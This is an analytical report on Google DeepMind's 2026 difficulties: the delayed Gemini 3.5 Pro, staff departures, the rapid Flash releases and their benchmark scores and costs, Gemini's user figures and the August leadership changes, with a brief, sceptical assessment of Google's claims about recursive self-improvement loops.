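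The military dispute began in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025. In May 2026, some DeepMind staff in London began campaigning for union recognition. Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, saying it would negotiate in good faith.

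Some people did leave over the contract. One was Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind for over two years, who gave the deal as a reason for resigning in June. Axios' sources said the deal came up often in exit interviews, and one described a "constant battle" for employees with moral objections. But Nolan found that many others had barely noticed it.

The Pentagon contract clearly harmed morale among some staff, but there is much less evidence that it delayed Gemini. Google was already setting up a team to fix Gemini's coding when it signed the contract in April. Turner worked on safety, and the reports do not identify anyone who left the coding effort because of the contract. Employees who objected to military work had little reason to move to OpenAI, which had signed a similar agreement, although Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

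Burnout is a more plausible cause, since tired engineers make mistakes and solve problems more slowly. Employees know whether they feel burned out, but they can't easily tell how many weeks burnout added to a release. Their account also suggests that the delay partly caused the low morale, because many were unhappy about being behind.

Google denied both that low morale had led to shortfalls in its models and that many people were leaving because of the Pentagon contract. It told Axios that its AI staff left at a lower rate in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted.

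A month later Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, published figures that looked much worse. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. The most recent comparable figures were 22 hires per departure for Anthropic, 5.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Meta. Google DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

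Both sets of figures can be correct. Google measured how many of its AI staff left, while Zeki compared departures with new hires. Zeki's ratio can fall when a lab hires more slowly, even if no more people leave. Zeki also relied on public information and left out managers and executives, so its data may miss some of the most important departures. Google's attrition rate has a similar weakness because it counts a junior engineer's departure the same as a Gemini leader's.

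Zeki also reported that DeepMind was losing ground in language models and multimodal systems, the field that mattered most here. Specialists in that field made up 19.2% of the people who left over the previous 12 months but only 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind probably still ended the year with more of these specialists than it started with, because two people joined for every one who left. At that rate, it would gain about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost, though the new arrivals may not have replaced the experience of those who left. Nolan's article calls the difference between the two percentages a net loss, but they are shares of different totals.

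### Shazeer, Jumper and the order of events

Google lost two prominent researchers in June, the month 3.5 Pro was due. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and within a day Jumper, Hassabis's fellow Nobel laureate, went to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed Jumper. Jumper's departure may have directly affected Google's coding effort, because he had been working on it in April, according to one person cited by The Star.

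These exits may have slowed the repair, but they came too late to have caused the original problem. Employees said the neglect of coding dated to the summer of 2025, Google formed the strike team in April, and Pichai admitted the gap in May. Press reports of the failed data change in late June do not link it to either man's departure.

SemiAnalysis put more of the blame on departures. According to 博阳, the firm said that most of DeepMind's best reinforcement-learning researchers had recently left, and that it had warned clients about large losses from that team months before August. This would matter a great deal, because agentic coding depends heavily on reinforcement learning, but 博阳's account gives no figures for the team. The best-known specialist to leave was David Silver, who had made his name with game-playing programs such as AlphaGo and left to start his own company. His exit weakened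 reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind but did not necessarily hurt Gemini's coding.

The evidence that the delay drove people out is stronger. Former employees told Bloomberg that frustration with Google's competitive position was one reason for the senior departures, according to The Next Web. The employees who spoke to Nolan agreed, but they also mentioned aggressive offers from well-funded competitors and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Google tried to keep some staff with large bonuses, and its spokesperson told Nolan that people regularly moved between technology companies.

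Researchers also had reasons to leave that predated the delay. Some had joined DeepMind to do open-ended science and ended up building products for Google. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had tightened its review of research papers and held some back for six months so that competitors could not benefit. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Some of these researchers might well have left even if 3.5 Pro had come out on time.

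The delay and the departures probably made each other worse from June onwards. Vinyals and Dean, who had led Gemini together from the start, left in August, so their exit cannot explain why the model missed its June date. But it left Kavukcuoglu as the only Gemini co-lead still at Google.

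## Why Google kept releasing smaller Flash models

While Gemini 3.5 Pro stayed in testing, Google released four models from its smaller, cheaper Flash line between 19 May and 2 September 2026. The same lab built both lines, with the same bureaucracy and chip shortage, so those problems alone can't explain why only Flash models kept coming out. Flash models were cheaper to change, and Google had good commercial reasons to keep changing them.

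### The four releases

The second Flash model came nine weeks after the first, and each later one came only about three weeks after the one before it. The models' progress is clearest on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software tasks. The table's scores for 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash come from Google DeepMind's model card (the technical summary a lab publishes with a model), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). The score for 3.7 Flash comes from Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, and Shao reported the one for 3.8 Flash.

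| Model | Release in 2026 | Launch price per million tokens (input / output) | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, for comparison | 19 February (preview) | $2.00 / $12.00 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | $1.50 / $9.00 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | $1.50 / $7.50 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | $0.75 / $3.75 | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | $0.75 / $3.75 | about 74% |

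Gemini 3.5 Flash already beat the larger 3.1 Pro on many agentic tasks. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), it scored 76.2% on a test of coding through a command line, against 70.3% for 3.1 Pro. It scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 40.2% against 44.4%. Google raised the price of Flash with this model, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. The design company Figma praised its balance of speed and quality, but the education platform Platzi found it slower and more expensive than earlier versions, according to Business Report.

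Google dealt with some of those complaints in 3.6 Flash. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index tests, the new model used 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash, and Google charged a sixth less per token, so output for the same work cost about 31% less. The same day, Google introduced 3.5 Flash-Lite, a still cheaper model for high-volume jobs, and 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model for governments and selected partners. The count of four excludes these two variants and a later Cyber version of 3.8, which bring the number of small models Google announced that summer to seven.

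With 3.7 Flash, Google improved coding and office work and halved the price until the end of the year. The model's score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 17.0% to 30.4%. Its index score was 56, four points higher than that of 3.6 Flash, mainly because of agentic tests, as Artificial Analysis (2026) found. Gemini 3.8 Flash added another three points. (Gemini 3 Pro's score of 73 in November 2025 came from an older version of the index, so it is not comparable.)

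### Why a small model is easier to change

Shao reported that people cited by the *Wall Street Journal* said Flash models take less computing capacity to modify than Pro models, so several research teams can try different approaches in parallel.

In a typical experiment, a team changes one part of the current model's training, such as the mix of practice tasks or how the scoring system rewards an attempt. It then trains the model for a while and tests whether it has improved. The computing needed per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses, so the same experiment needs more computing on a larger model. Reinforcement learning requires still more because the model has to generate every attempt itself.

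Suppose, hypothetically, that a Pro model takes five times as much compute to train as a Flash model. A lab with enough chips to run ten Flash experiments at once could then run only two Pro experiments. If each idea has a one in five chance of working, independently of the others, the lab has an 89% chance of at least one success with Flash but only 36% with Pro. After a few rounds, the lab could have found several improvements for Flash and none for Pro.

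Google also seems to have repeatedly improved one model that summer instead of training four from scratch. According to the model cards, each Flash model was based on the one before it, starting from Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) warned that the model's knowledge ran to March 2026 in some fields but only to January 2025 in others, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. This gap suggests Google added newer data to an old pre-trained model rather than repeating months of pre-training.

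This approach improved some abilities much more than others. Between 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the score on DeepSWE rose by about 25 percentage points, while the score on HLE-Verified, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, rose only from 51.2% to 54.9%. A lab can train a small model to work through a software project more carefully, but this training adds little to the model's general knowledge, which depends more on pre-training and size.

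On the July earnings call, Pichai said the next generation at the frontier would need "much larger base models", meaning larger pre-trained models, and that Google would need Gemini 4 to compete there (Alphabet, 2026). He did not apply this to Gemini 3.5 Pro. But if he was right, Google could not have caught up with the leaders just by giving its existing Pro model the post-training that worked so well on Flash.

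Smaller updates may also have needed less safety testing. Google relied largely on its earlier assessment of 3.1 Pro for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, with extra tests for cybersecurity, because it judged that neither model had significant new dangerous abilities. It likewise relied on its assessment of 3.7 Flash for 3.8 Flash. A more capable Pro model would probably have needed a full assessment. But a full assessment can't explain much of the delay, since Google assessed 3.7 Flash in full and still released it 23 days after 3.6 Flash.

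### Rising demand and scarce chips

Pichai told investors in July that Flash was in great demand because it "hits the sweet spot of performance and cost". By then, developers and companies were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's model APIs, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

The figure covers all the models Google offers this way, and Google did not say how much of the traffic went to Flash. Token counts also rise when a model writes more for the same job, so useful work may have grown more slowly. Still, Google could not keep up with demand. It raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. It also planned to use other companies' computing capacity from the third quarter, although this would reduce Google Cloud's profit margin.

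The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* observed that Pichai presented the shortage of computing capacity as a sign of momentum, not strain. The shortage also gave Google a reason to improve its cheap models first. A chip can produce more answers in an hour with a small model than with a large one, so customers who moved to Flash left more capacity for everyone else. A popular new Pro model would have made the shortage worse. Still, Google did not openly put Flash ahead of large models. On the July call, before the August leadership changes, Pichai said that frontier development already had priority for Google's TPUs.

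Another reason was that Google used Flash models in its own products. More than a billion people a month used AI Mode, the chatbot-style version of Google Search, which ran on Flash models such as 3.5 and 3.8. At that scale, tiny savings on each answer add up to a lot of money, and Pichai told investors that the cost of an AI Mode response had fallen to its lowest level since launch. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* suggested that a frontier model might matter less to Google's daily business than to the race for AGI.

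### The cost of a solved coding task

DeepSWE is a good test of whether a small model can replace a large one because it measures both success and cost. The data company Datacurve wrote the benchmark's 113 tasks from scratch, using 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, a coding agent works on each task alone and without internet access, and a hand-written program checks whether the software behaves correctly. Each model attempts every task four times, for a total of 452 attempts.

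Shao reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, a larger model from Anthropic, each passed about 74% of their attempts, with overlapping margins of error. Gemini used more tokens and steps, but its tokens were so much cheaper that an average attempt cost $2.36, compared with $11.84 for Opus.

A customer pays for failed attempts too. With 3.8 Flash, 100 attempts cost $236 and solve about 74 tasks, or $3.19 per solved task. With Opus, 100 attempts cost $1,184, or $16 per solved task. These figures leave out the cost of finding out which attempts failed, which the benchmark does with a checking program. At a company, someone may have to review the code, and their time could easily cost more than the model.

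The gap also depends on an introductory price, which Google plans to double on 1 January 2027 to $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. If the model's token use stays the same, an attempt will then cost $4.72 and a solved task about $6.38, still well under half the cost with Opus.

Flash did not have as large an advantage over other inexpensive models. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67% on DeepSWE, against 49% for 3.6 Flash, and Luna's tokens were cheaper. This may help explain why Google halved Flash's price three weeks later. By September, 3.8 Flash was only moderately better value than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. At medium effort, it matched Terra's index score of 57 and cost $0.41 per task, against Terra's $0.53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

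At high effort, 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash ($0.58 against $0.40), although Google charged the same price per token. The new model wrote 30% more output tokens per task. It also took more turns in agentic tests, which increases input costs because an agent usually reprocesses the earlier conversation on each turn. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* attributes this to a design choice, saying the model "works harder" on difficult tasks by reasoning for longer and calling its tools repeatedly.

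Much of the improvement from 3.7 to 3.8 therefore came from spending more on each task. At high effort, 3.7 Flash scored 56 on the index for $0.40 per task, while 3.8 Flash scored 57 at medium effort for $0.41. The other two points of the three-point gain cost a further 17 cents per task. Google suggested that customers who cared most about efficiency could lower the effort setting or stay with 3.7 Flash.

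### The self-improvement loops

In its announcement of 3.8 Flash, Google also wrote that "long-running agentic loops designed to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models" had further accelerated the release. Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that the model was "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI", short for recursive self-improvement.

Shao pointed out that this was a more direct claim than Google had made with earlier Flash models. In May, Google had used the term "self-improvement loop" for two agents that built and played a game. In August, it showed three agents using 3.7 Flash to help train a separate robotics model. September was the first time Google described loops that refined the Gemini models themselves.

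In a loop of this kind, agents might test a model, study its failures, write practice tasks that target those failures, start another round of training and test the result. Google did not say which of these steps its agents carried out, how many rounds they completed or what people still had to do. The same announcement attributed the gains in coding and reasoning to several innovations, including difficult cybersecurity training, rather than to the loops alone.

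Full recursive self-improvement would also require the improved model to take over the next round of research and do it better than its predecessor. Automated testing and retraining can speed up development without meeting that requirement, for instance if people still choose the goals, invent the methods and decide which results to keep.

Google's safety assessment suggests that the Flash models could not do this alone. In August, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a complete research project without human help. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) found no material increase in the abilities that the company tracks for safety, which include AI research. Google may have used a stronger unreleased model to run the loops, which would make them more powerful than this assessment implies. In that case, a larger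 model was improving a smaller one, which isn't self-improvement in the strict sense.

The test results don't show improvement speeding up either. The index score rose four points with 3.7 Flash and three with 3.8 Flash, over about the same amount of time, and customers got the full three-point gain only by paying more per task. One release is too little to judge a method by, but these results offer little support for Yao's "giant leap".

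Shao suggested that Flash may be easier to improve in this way than Pro. Each round of a loop has to train and test a changed model, so a loop that is affordable with a small model may be too expensive with a large one. Some changes may also work only on the small model, for example by correcting weaknesses that a larger one doesn't have. Better practice tasks and training methods should carry over to larger models more easily. Google said it looked forward to using the algorithmic innovations behind 3.7 Flash in future models, but it had not yet shown that they worked at a larger scale.

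### A deliberate choice or a substitute

Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked Pichai on the July call whether Flash was in the right part of the market, given how crowded the cheap end had become. Pichai answered that Google wanted the best model at every price, which was why it had Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro. He also said that releasing models almost monthly was part of the plan while Google built Gemini 4.

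This supports the view that Google chose to concentrate on cheap models, at least for a time. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) attributed Google's July emphasis on efficiency to competition from open-source models and companies' complaints about AI spending. Google also served a billion people with Flash, so it would have kept improving the model even if 3.5 Pro had come out on time.

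But Google wanted a flagship as well as Flash. In July it still planned to release 3.5 Pro, and Pichai told Sandler that having the best frontier models was very important. When 3.7 Flash came out in August, Google would not discuss the status of the larger model, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*.

Google began releasing Flash models every three weeks only after it missed its June date, which fits the idea that they were a substitute for the Pro model. Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant* suggested that the frequent Flash releases gave Google more time to finish 3.5 Pro. They also gave Google something new to offer developers. However, Google had begun its push to improve coding months earlier, and that work could have started to produce results in July regardless of what happened to the Pro model.

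Google probably planned to release Flash models often, but not as substitutes for its flagship. By September it was calling 3.8 Flash its "best reasoning and coding model yet", a description it would normally have used for a Pro model.

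## How far Gemini trailed ChatGPT and Claude

On 22 July 2026, Pichai told investors that the Gemini app had 950 million monthly users. The next day, Axios quoted a Google DeepMind employee saying "We're behind". Both were right, because Pichai was counting users while the employee was comparing the abilities of Google's models with those of its competitors.

### How the Intelligence Index works

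Nolan and Shao both used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to judge Google's position. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself instead of collecting the scores that labs publish, and the index is a weighted average of the results.

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights when it revised the index on 16 June. Three agentic tests made up half of the index. GDPval-AA (20%) tests office work such as preparing presentations, Terminal-Bench (16%) tests coding through a command line, and τ³-Banking (14%) tests the use of software tools in a simulated bank. Humanity's Last Exam counted for 12%. The remaining tests covered factual knowledge, scientific coding, physics and reasoning over long documents.

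The revision gave more weight to agentic work and replaced some tests with harder ones, which changed the order of Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 57 in February to 46 on the new version. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell less, from the 55 that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May to 50. Flash, the smaller model, went from two points behind Pro to four points ahead, although neither model had changed.

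Scores from before and after June are therefore not comparable. The gap between two models on the same version is more informative, but it still depends on how Artificial Analysis weights each skill.

### From first place to tenth

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) put Gemini 3 Pro three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2025. The model ranked first on five of the ten tests then in use and second on two agentic ones. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Google still led in February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in six of ten categories, including agentic coding. Some Google engineers said the company had neglected coding since the summer of 2025, but any such neglect was not yet visible in the agentic coding result.

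Google then lost the lead quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Google's best | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 57 | GPT-5.2: 51 | Claude Opus 4.6: 53 |
| 16 June | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 50 | GPT-5.5: 55 | Claude Opus 4.8: 56 |
| 5 August | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 50 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | Claude Opus 5: 61 |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 59 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 |

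The June row leaves out Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 but was unavailable that week, just after the US export control order. After it returned, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the leading models in July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and it took first place.

Google's July release did not narrow the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) found that Gemini 3.6 Flash was faster and cheaper than 3.5 Flash but no more capable overall. On 5 August, the day Hassabis stepped down, Google's best model was 11 points behind Anthropic's and nine behind OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) also gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a score of 57, and xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scores of 54.

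Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that the same ranking put 3.6 Flash behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and "one or two" Chinese labs. "One or two" makes sense because Kimi K3 was seven points ahead of Google, but another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had led by only one point in July.

A good part of the 11 points comes from one test of office work, GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis compares models' work in pairs to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to put the rating on the index's scale. Opus 5 was rated 1852 and 3.6 Flash 1421, a difference of 431 points, or about 0.22 on that scale. The test has a 20% weight in the index, so the difference comes to roughly four index points.

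The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) made a small correction to its grading. Opus 5 and 3.6 Flash each ended up two points higher, so the gap between them stayed the same.

By 2 September Gemini 3.8 Flash had reached 59, seven points behind Anthropic and two behind OpenAI. Shao reported that it ranked tenth, but that ranking counts models, and Anthropic alone had three above Google's. Among companies, Google was sixth at best. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) placed it behind Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of GLM-5.3. Meta's model scored 61 and cost slightly less per task than Google's, so low cost does not explain Google's lower rank.

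Google was months behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Twelve weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Google's best model still scored three points lower. It also trailed GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out for about eight weeks.

These comparisons set a small Google model against other companies' flagships, because Google had no newer flagship to compare. Google's small model roughly matched a competitor's in July, when Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 50 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51. Outside the index, Artificial Analysis found in August that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the most reliable answers to complex questions about spreadsheets and documents, with 60% against 54% for Opus 5. It also came first in a test of automating work across business software.

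### Coding agents and developers' choices

Hill-Smith told Nolan that Google's models significantly lagged competitors' on tests of coding agents. Google DeepMind's own results from May were more mixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of varied software tasks, against 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. But it beat Opus on Terminal-Bench, and it beat both on MCP Atlas, a test of jobs that combine several software tools. Google had no reason to make up a loss to its competitors, so the SWE-Bench Pro result is good evidence of a real gap.

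The gap had narrowed by September, when Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks. Hill-Smith's judgement was fair in early August but would have been too harsh a month later, at least on that test.

Developers were much slower to adopt Gemini. In July Axios reported that no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies through one connection. Switching models there is easy, so the ranking is a reasonable sign of what OpenRouter's customers prefer, but it excludes the heavy traffic through Google's own APIs.

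Google also appears to trail in coding tools. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributed 136.1 million code changes on the public part of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to particular agents. Claude Code accounted for 77% of them. Together with Cursor and Replit Agent, it made up 91%, leaving at most 9% for Google. The exact shares are unreliable because Amplifying counts finished proposals for some agents and every small saved change for others. It also can't see private code, where most companies do their work.

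Google was just as far behind in downloads, though the leader was different. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* put weekly downloads from npm, a public library of software packages, at 10.9 million for OpenAI's Codex, 8.2 million for Claude Code and 721,000 for Google's command-line tools. These are not user counts, because one developer can cause many downloads, and Anthropic encourages people to install Claude Code another way. Even so, these limitations probably don't explain a lead of more than ten to one.

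Pichai said in July that Antigravity, Google's coding product, had more than 2.4 million weekly users, and that more than 9 million developers a month were building with Google's models.

### What the 950 million figure counts

The figure comes from Alphabet's results for the second quarter of 2026. Pichai gave it on the earnings call on 22 July, and he and Hassabis repeated it in their notes to staff on 5 August as "over" or "more than" 950 million.

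The figure counts people who used the Gemini app in a month. Google did not define an active user in either place, so someone who asked one question probably counts the same as someone who used the app all day. The figure doesn't show how many people paid, which model answered them or whether they also used ChatGPT.

It also leaves out much of Gemini's audience. Google separately reported more than a billion monthly users for AI Mode in Search. Many people presumably use both products, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Developers who build on Gemini through the API are a third group.

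Google reported more than 450 million monthly users for the Gemini app in July 2025, and the number had passed 650 million by November. It reached 750 million in February 2026, according to The Decoder, and 950 million in July. Pichai also said that the number of daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users had only slightly more than doubled, so the share who opened the app on a typical day must have risen by about 40%, which is a better sign for Google than the growth in monthly users.

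But the figure can't show whether Google lost users because of the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Pichai announced the figure only 22 days after the end of June, and most of the growth since February had probably happened while people still expected Google to release the model on time.

### Comparing Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI reports weekly rather than monthly users. On 31 August, it reported more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company had announced a billion active users earlier in the summer, but that total also included Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to CTV News. It had announced 900 million weekly users in late February and had reportedly hoped to reach a billion sooner.

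ChatGPT led Gemini by more than the 50 million users that the published figures suggest, because ChatGPT's 1 billion was a weekly count and Gemini's 950 million was a monthly one. A monthly count includes everyone who used the product in any week of that month, and many people don't use it every week. ChatGPT's monthly total must therefore have been higher than 1 billion, and Gemini's weekly total lower than 950 million. Neither company published enough data to calculate the actual gap.

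Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable number for Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reported outside estimates of rapid growth. The share of new users of Claude's website who were still using it after six months had also risen from 25% to 45%. However, growth and retention rates don't show how many people use Claude.

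The best like-for-like comparison is a US forecast. In *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, eMarketer predicted that 30% of US internet users would use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8% would use Gemini and 5.4% would use Claude. If that is roughly right, Gemini had nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's US audience and four times Claude's, even though Anthropic had the highest-scoring models.

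### Why the app grew without a new flagship

Google can put Gemini in front of people who never went looking for a chatbot, because it has built Gemini into its Android operating system, Chrome browser and Workspace office programs. Many people try the assistant already on their phone before they consider another. Search users also see AI answers without installing anything. Google did not break down the 950 million by device or by how people found the app, so the size of this effect is unknown.

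Free access helps explain why Gemini and ChatGPT both had such large audiences, but not why Gemini's grew faster, because both offer a free version. Google has a huge advertising business to pay for the basic Gemini app, and OpenAI began selling advertisements for the free version of ChatGPT in 2026.

New features that didn't need Gemini 3.5 Pro also brought people in. Pichai said the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day had risen 40% since Google launched its Omni model in May. He also mentioned Daily Brief and Gemini Spark, a personal agent.

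A small model was good enough for most everyday requests, and Google put 3.5 Flash into both the Gemini app and AI Mode in May. The index on which Gemini trailed by 11 points gives half its weight to agentic work. Someone who wants a recipe or a polite email is unlikely to notice that gap, but a programmer who hands an agent a day's work will, and the programmer's employer may be spending far more than the average app user.

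### Whether Google needs the best model

Hill-Smith told Nolan that the quality of their models was close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, because models were so central to what they did. He thought Google could do very well in AI overall without being at the frontier, because it also owned the chips, the cloud service and the products. Hassabis went further in his August 2026 note, writing that Google was the only company with the "full stack" and was world-class at every layer, including frontier models, although its frontier models were not world-class at the time.

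The financial results support Hill-Smith's view. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion in the second quarter, and its backlog of signed contracts reached $514 billion. Nearly 90 of the 100 largest American companies, as ranked by *Fortune*, used Gemini Enterprise, though Google did not say how heavily.

Google even profited from Claude's success. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) explained that Google was one of Anthropic's two largest suppliers of computing power and also resold Claude to its own cloud customers. Alphabet also owned roughly 14% of Anthropic. The rising value of that stake provided about $80 billion of Alphabet's $112.1 billion net income for the quarter, according to The Next Web. The gain was on paper, and Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative as it spent heavily on AI. Cloud growth is also weak evidence of demand for Gemini,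 since Google earns money from customers who rent its chips to run something else.

The opposing case is that coding brings in both the money and the data for the next model. Anthropic concentrated on coding and business customers, and its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. The second-quarter figure was equal to nearly half of Google Cloud's revenue, though Anthropic had a small fraction of Google's audience and no advertising. Business customers who did not use Claude for coding spent an average of less than $75 per user a month, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. This is consistent with programmers spending much more, but confirming that would require the same average for programmers.

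The argument about data is more worrying for Google, because far fewer developers used its coding tools and it had less real work to learn from. Anthropic made a stronger version of this argument to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's core plan as recursive self-improvement, and noted Anthropic's warning that it would lose to competitors if it failed to achieve this. Brin had pushed Google's coding effort for much the same reason. If Anthropic and Brin are right, a billion users of a good-enough chatbot would not make up for falling behind in coding, because the leader's models would improve faster and faster.

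Between 5 August and 2 September, Google narrowed its gap with Anthropic from 11 points to seven, and with OpenAI from nine to two. Meta climbed from 43 in April to 61 in September, although a few of those points came from the change in grading. These results don't show a runaway lead, though four weeks is a short period and the labs had stronger unreleased models. A company with enough chips and money could still catch up quickly, and Google had more of both than almost anyone.

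## Whether the delays led to the leadership changes

Google has never said that it changed DeepMind's leadership because Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. Most press reports mentioned both events without saying that one caused the other. Kavukcuoglu had begun taking over Gemini about a year before the delay, so the delay can't explain why he gained power, though it may have affected when Google made the change official.

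### What the press claimed

On the day of the announcement, Nolan wrote in Fortune that the leadership change came at a difficult time for Google. She mentioned the late flagship model and the departures from Gemini's leadership, but did not say that either had caused the change. She also described the change as formalising a shift away from day-to-day management, which implies that the shift had already started.

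Fortune went further in its headline of 10 August, blaming stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout for the "unraveling" of DeepMind. But in Nolan's article, this included the departures, the union dispute and the low morale as well as Hassabis's change of job. Only one person she quoted, a DeepMind engineer, connected Google's trouble with its models to the reshuffle. The engineer said that the company was having "a big internal debacle", and that "this might have also contributed to speeding up some of these power shifts". The engineer also said that Google usually responds with a huge reorganisation when something performs badly.

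The engineer was describing Google's habits and did not claim to know why Pichai had acted. The same person said the company had already been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis, so even this source did not think the trouble had started the change. Nolan added that Mountain View "may well have run out of patience", but that was her own inference. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) retold the story in Fortune's newsletter six days later using Nolan's interviews, so it is not separate evidence.

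After interviewing seven people who knew about Gemini's development, Cai made the broader claim in Reuters on 12 August that the reorganisation was part of Google's effort to have the best models. That links the change to Google's competitive position against Anthropic and OpenAI. The flagship's delay had weakened that position, but Google would have had reason to reorganise even if 3.5 Pro had come out on time but been mediocre.

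### Google's explanation

Google presented the change as Hassabis's choice. Pichai told staff that he and Hassabis had "been long discussing" a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI, and that Hassabis already spent much of his time on work outside the company. Hassabis wrote that he had "decided that now is the right time" because AGI felt close. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that a Google spokesperson said Hassabis's move and Dean's exit, which came on the same day, were not connected.

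Alphabet gave no details about what had prompted the moves or why they coincided, Cai reported that day in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. Axios noted that Google did not attribute the change to delays, which is weaker than a denial.

Neither of the two published notes mentions Gemini 3.5 Pro, but Pichai wrote that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve" and had to speed up its work. He presented the new roles as a way to do this while also shaping AGI. In his memo, which Axios quoted, Kavukcuoglu told staff to work with "absolute intention and velocity". By Google's own account, then, faster progress was one aim of the reorganisation. A late flagship model is an obvious reason to want more speed, but Google had been trying to catch up since the spring.

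Some independent evidence supports the claim that Hassabis wanted a different job. In July he proposed a US-led body through which AI companies would regulate themselves, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and he had discussed the idea with politicians in several countries. These details are from 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report whose sources said his decision had not been hasty. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said under his own name that Hassabis had been acting as a statesman for AI for some time and that Kavukcuoglu had long been running the lab's research. Mallaby thought the announcement only made this official.

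It is harder to check whether Dean's exit was unconnected. Dean's group had shown its plans to an investor a few weeks earlier, so Google may have had time to choose when to announce both changes. Even if Google chose to announce them together, the two men could have left their posts for different reasons.

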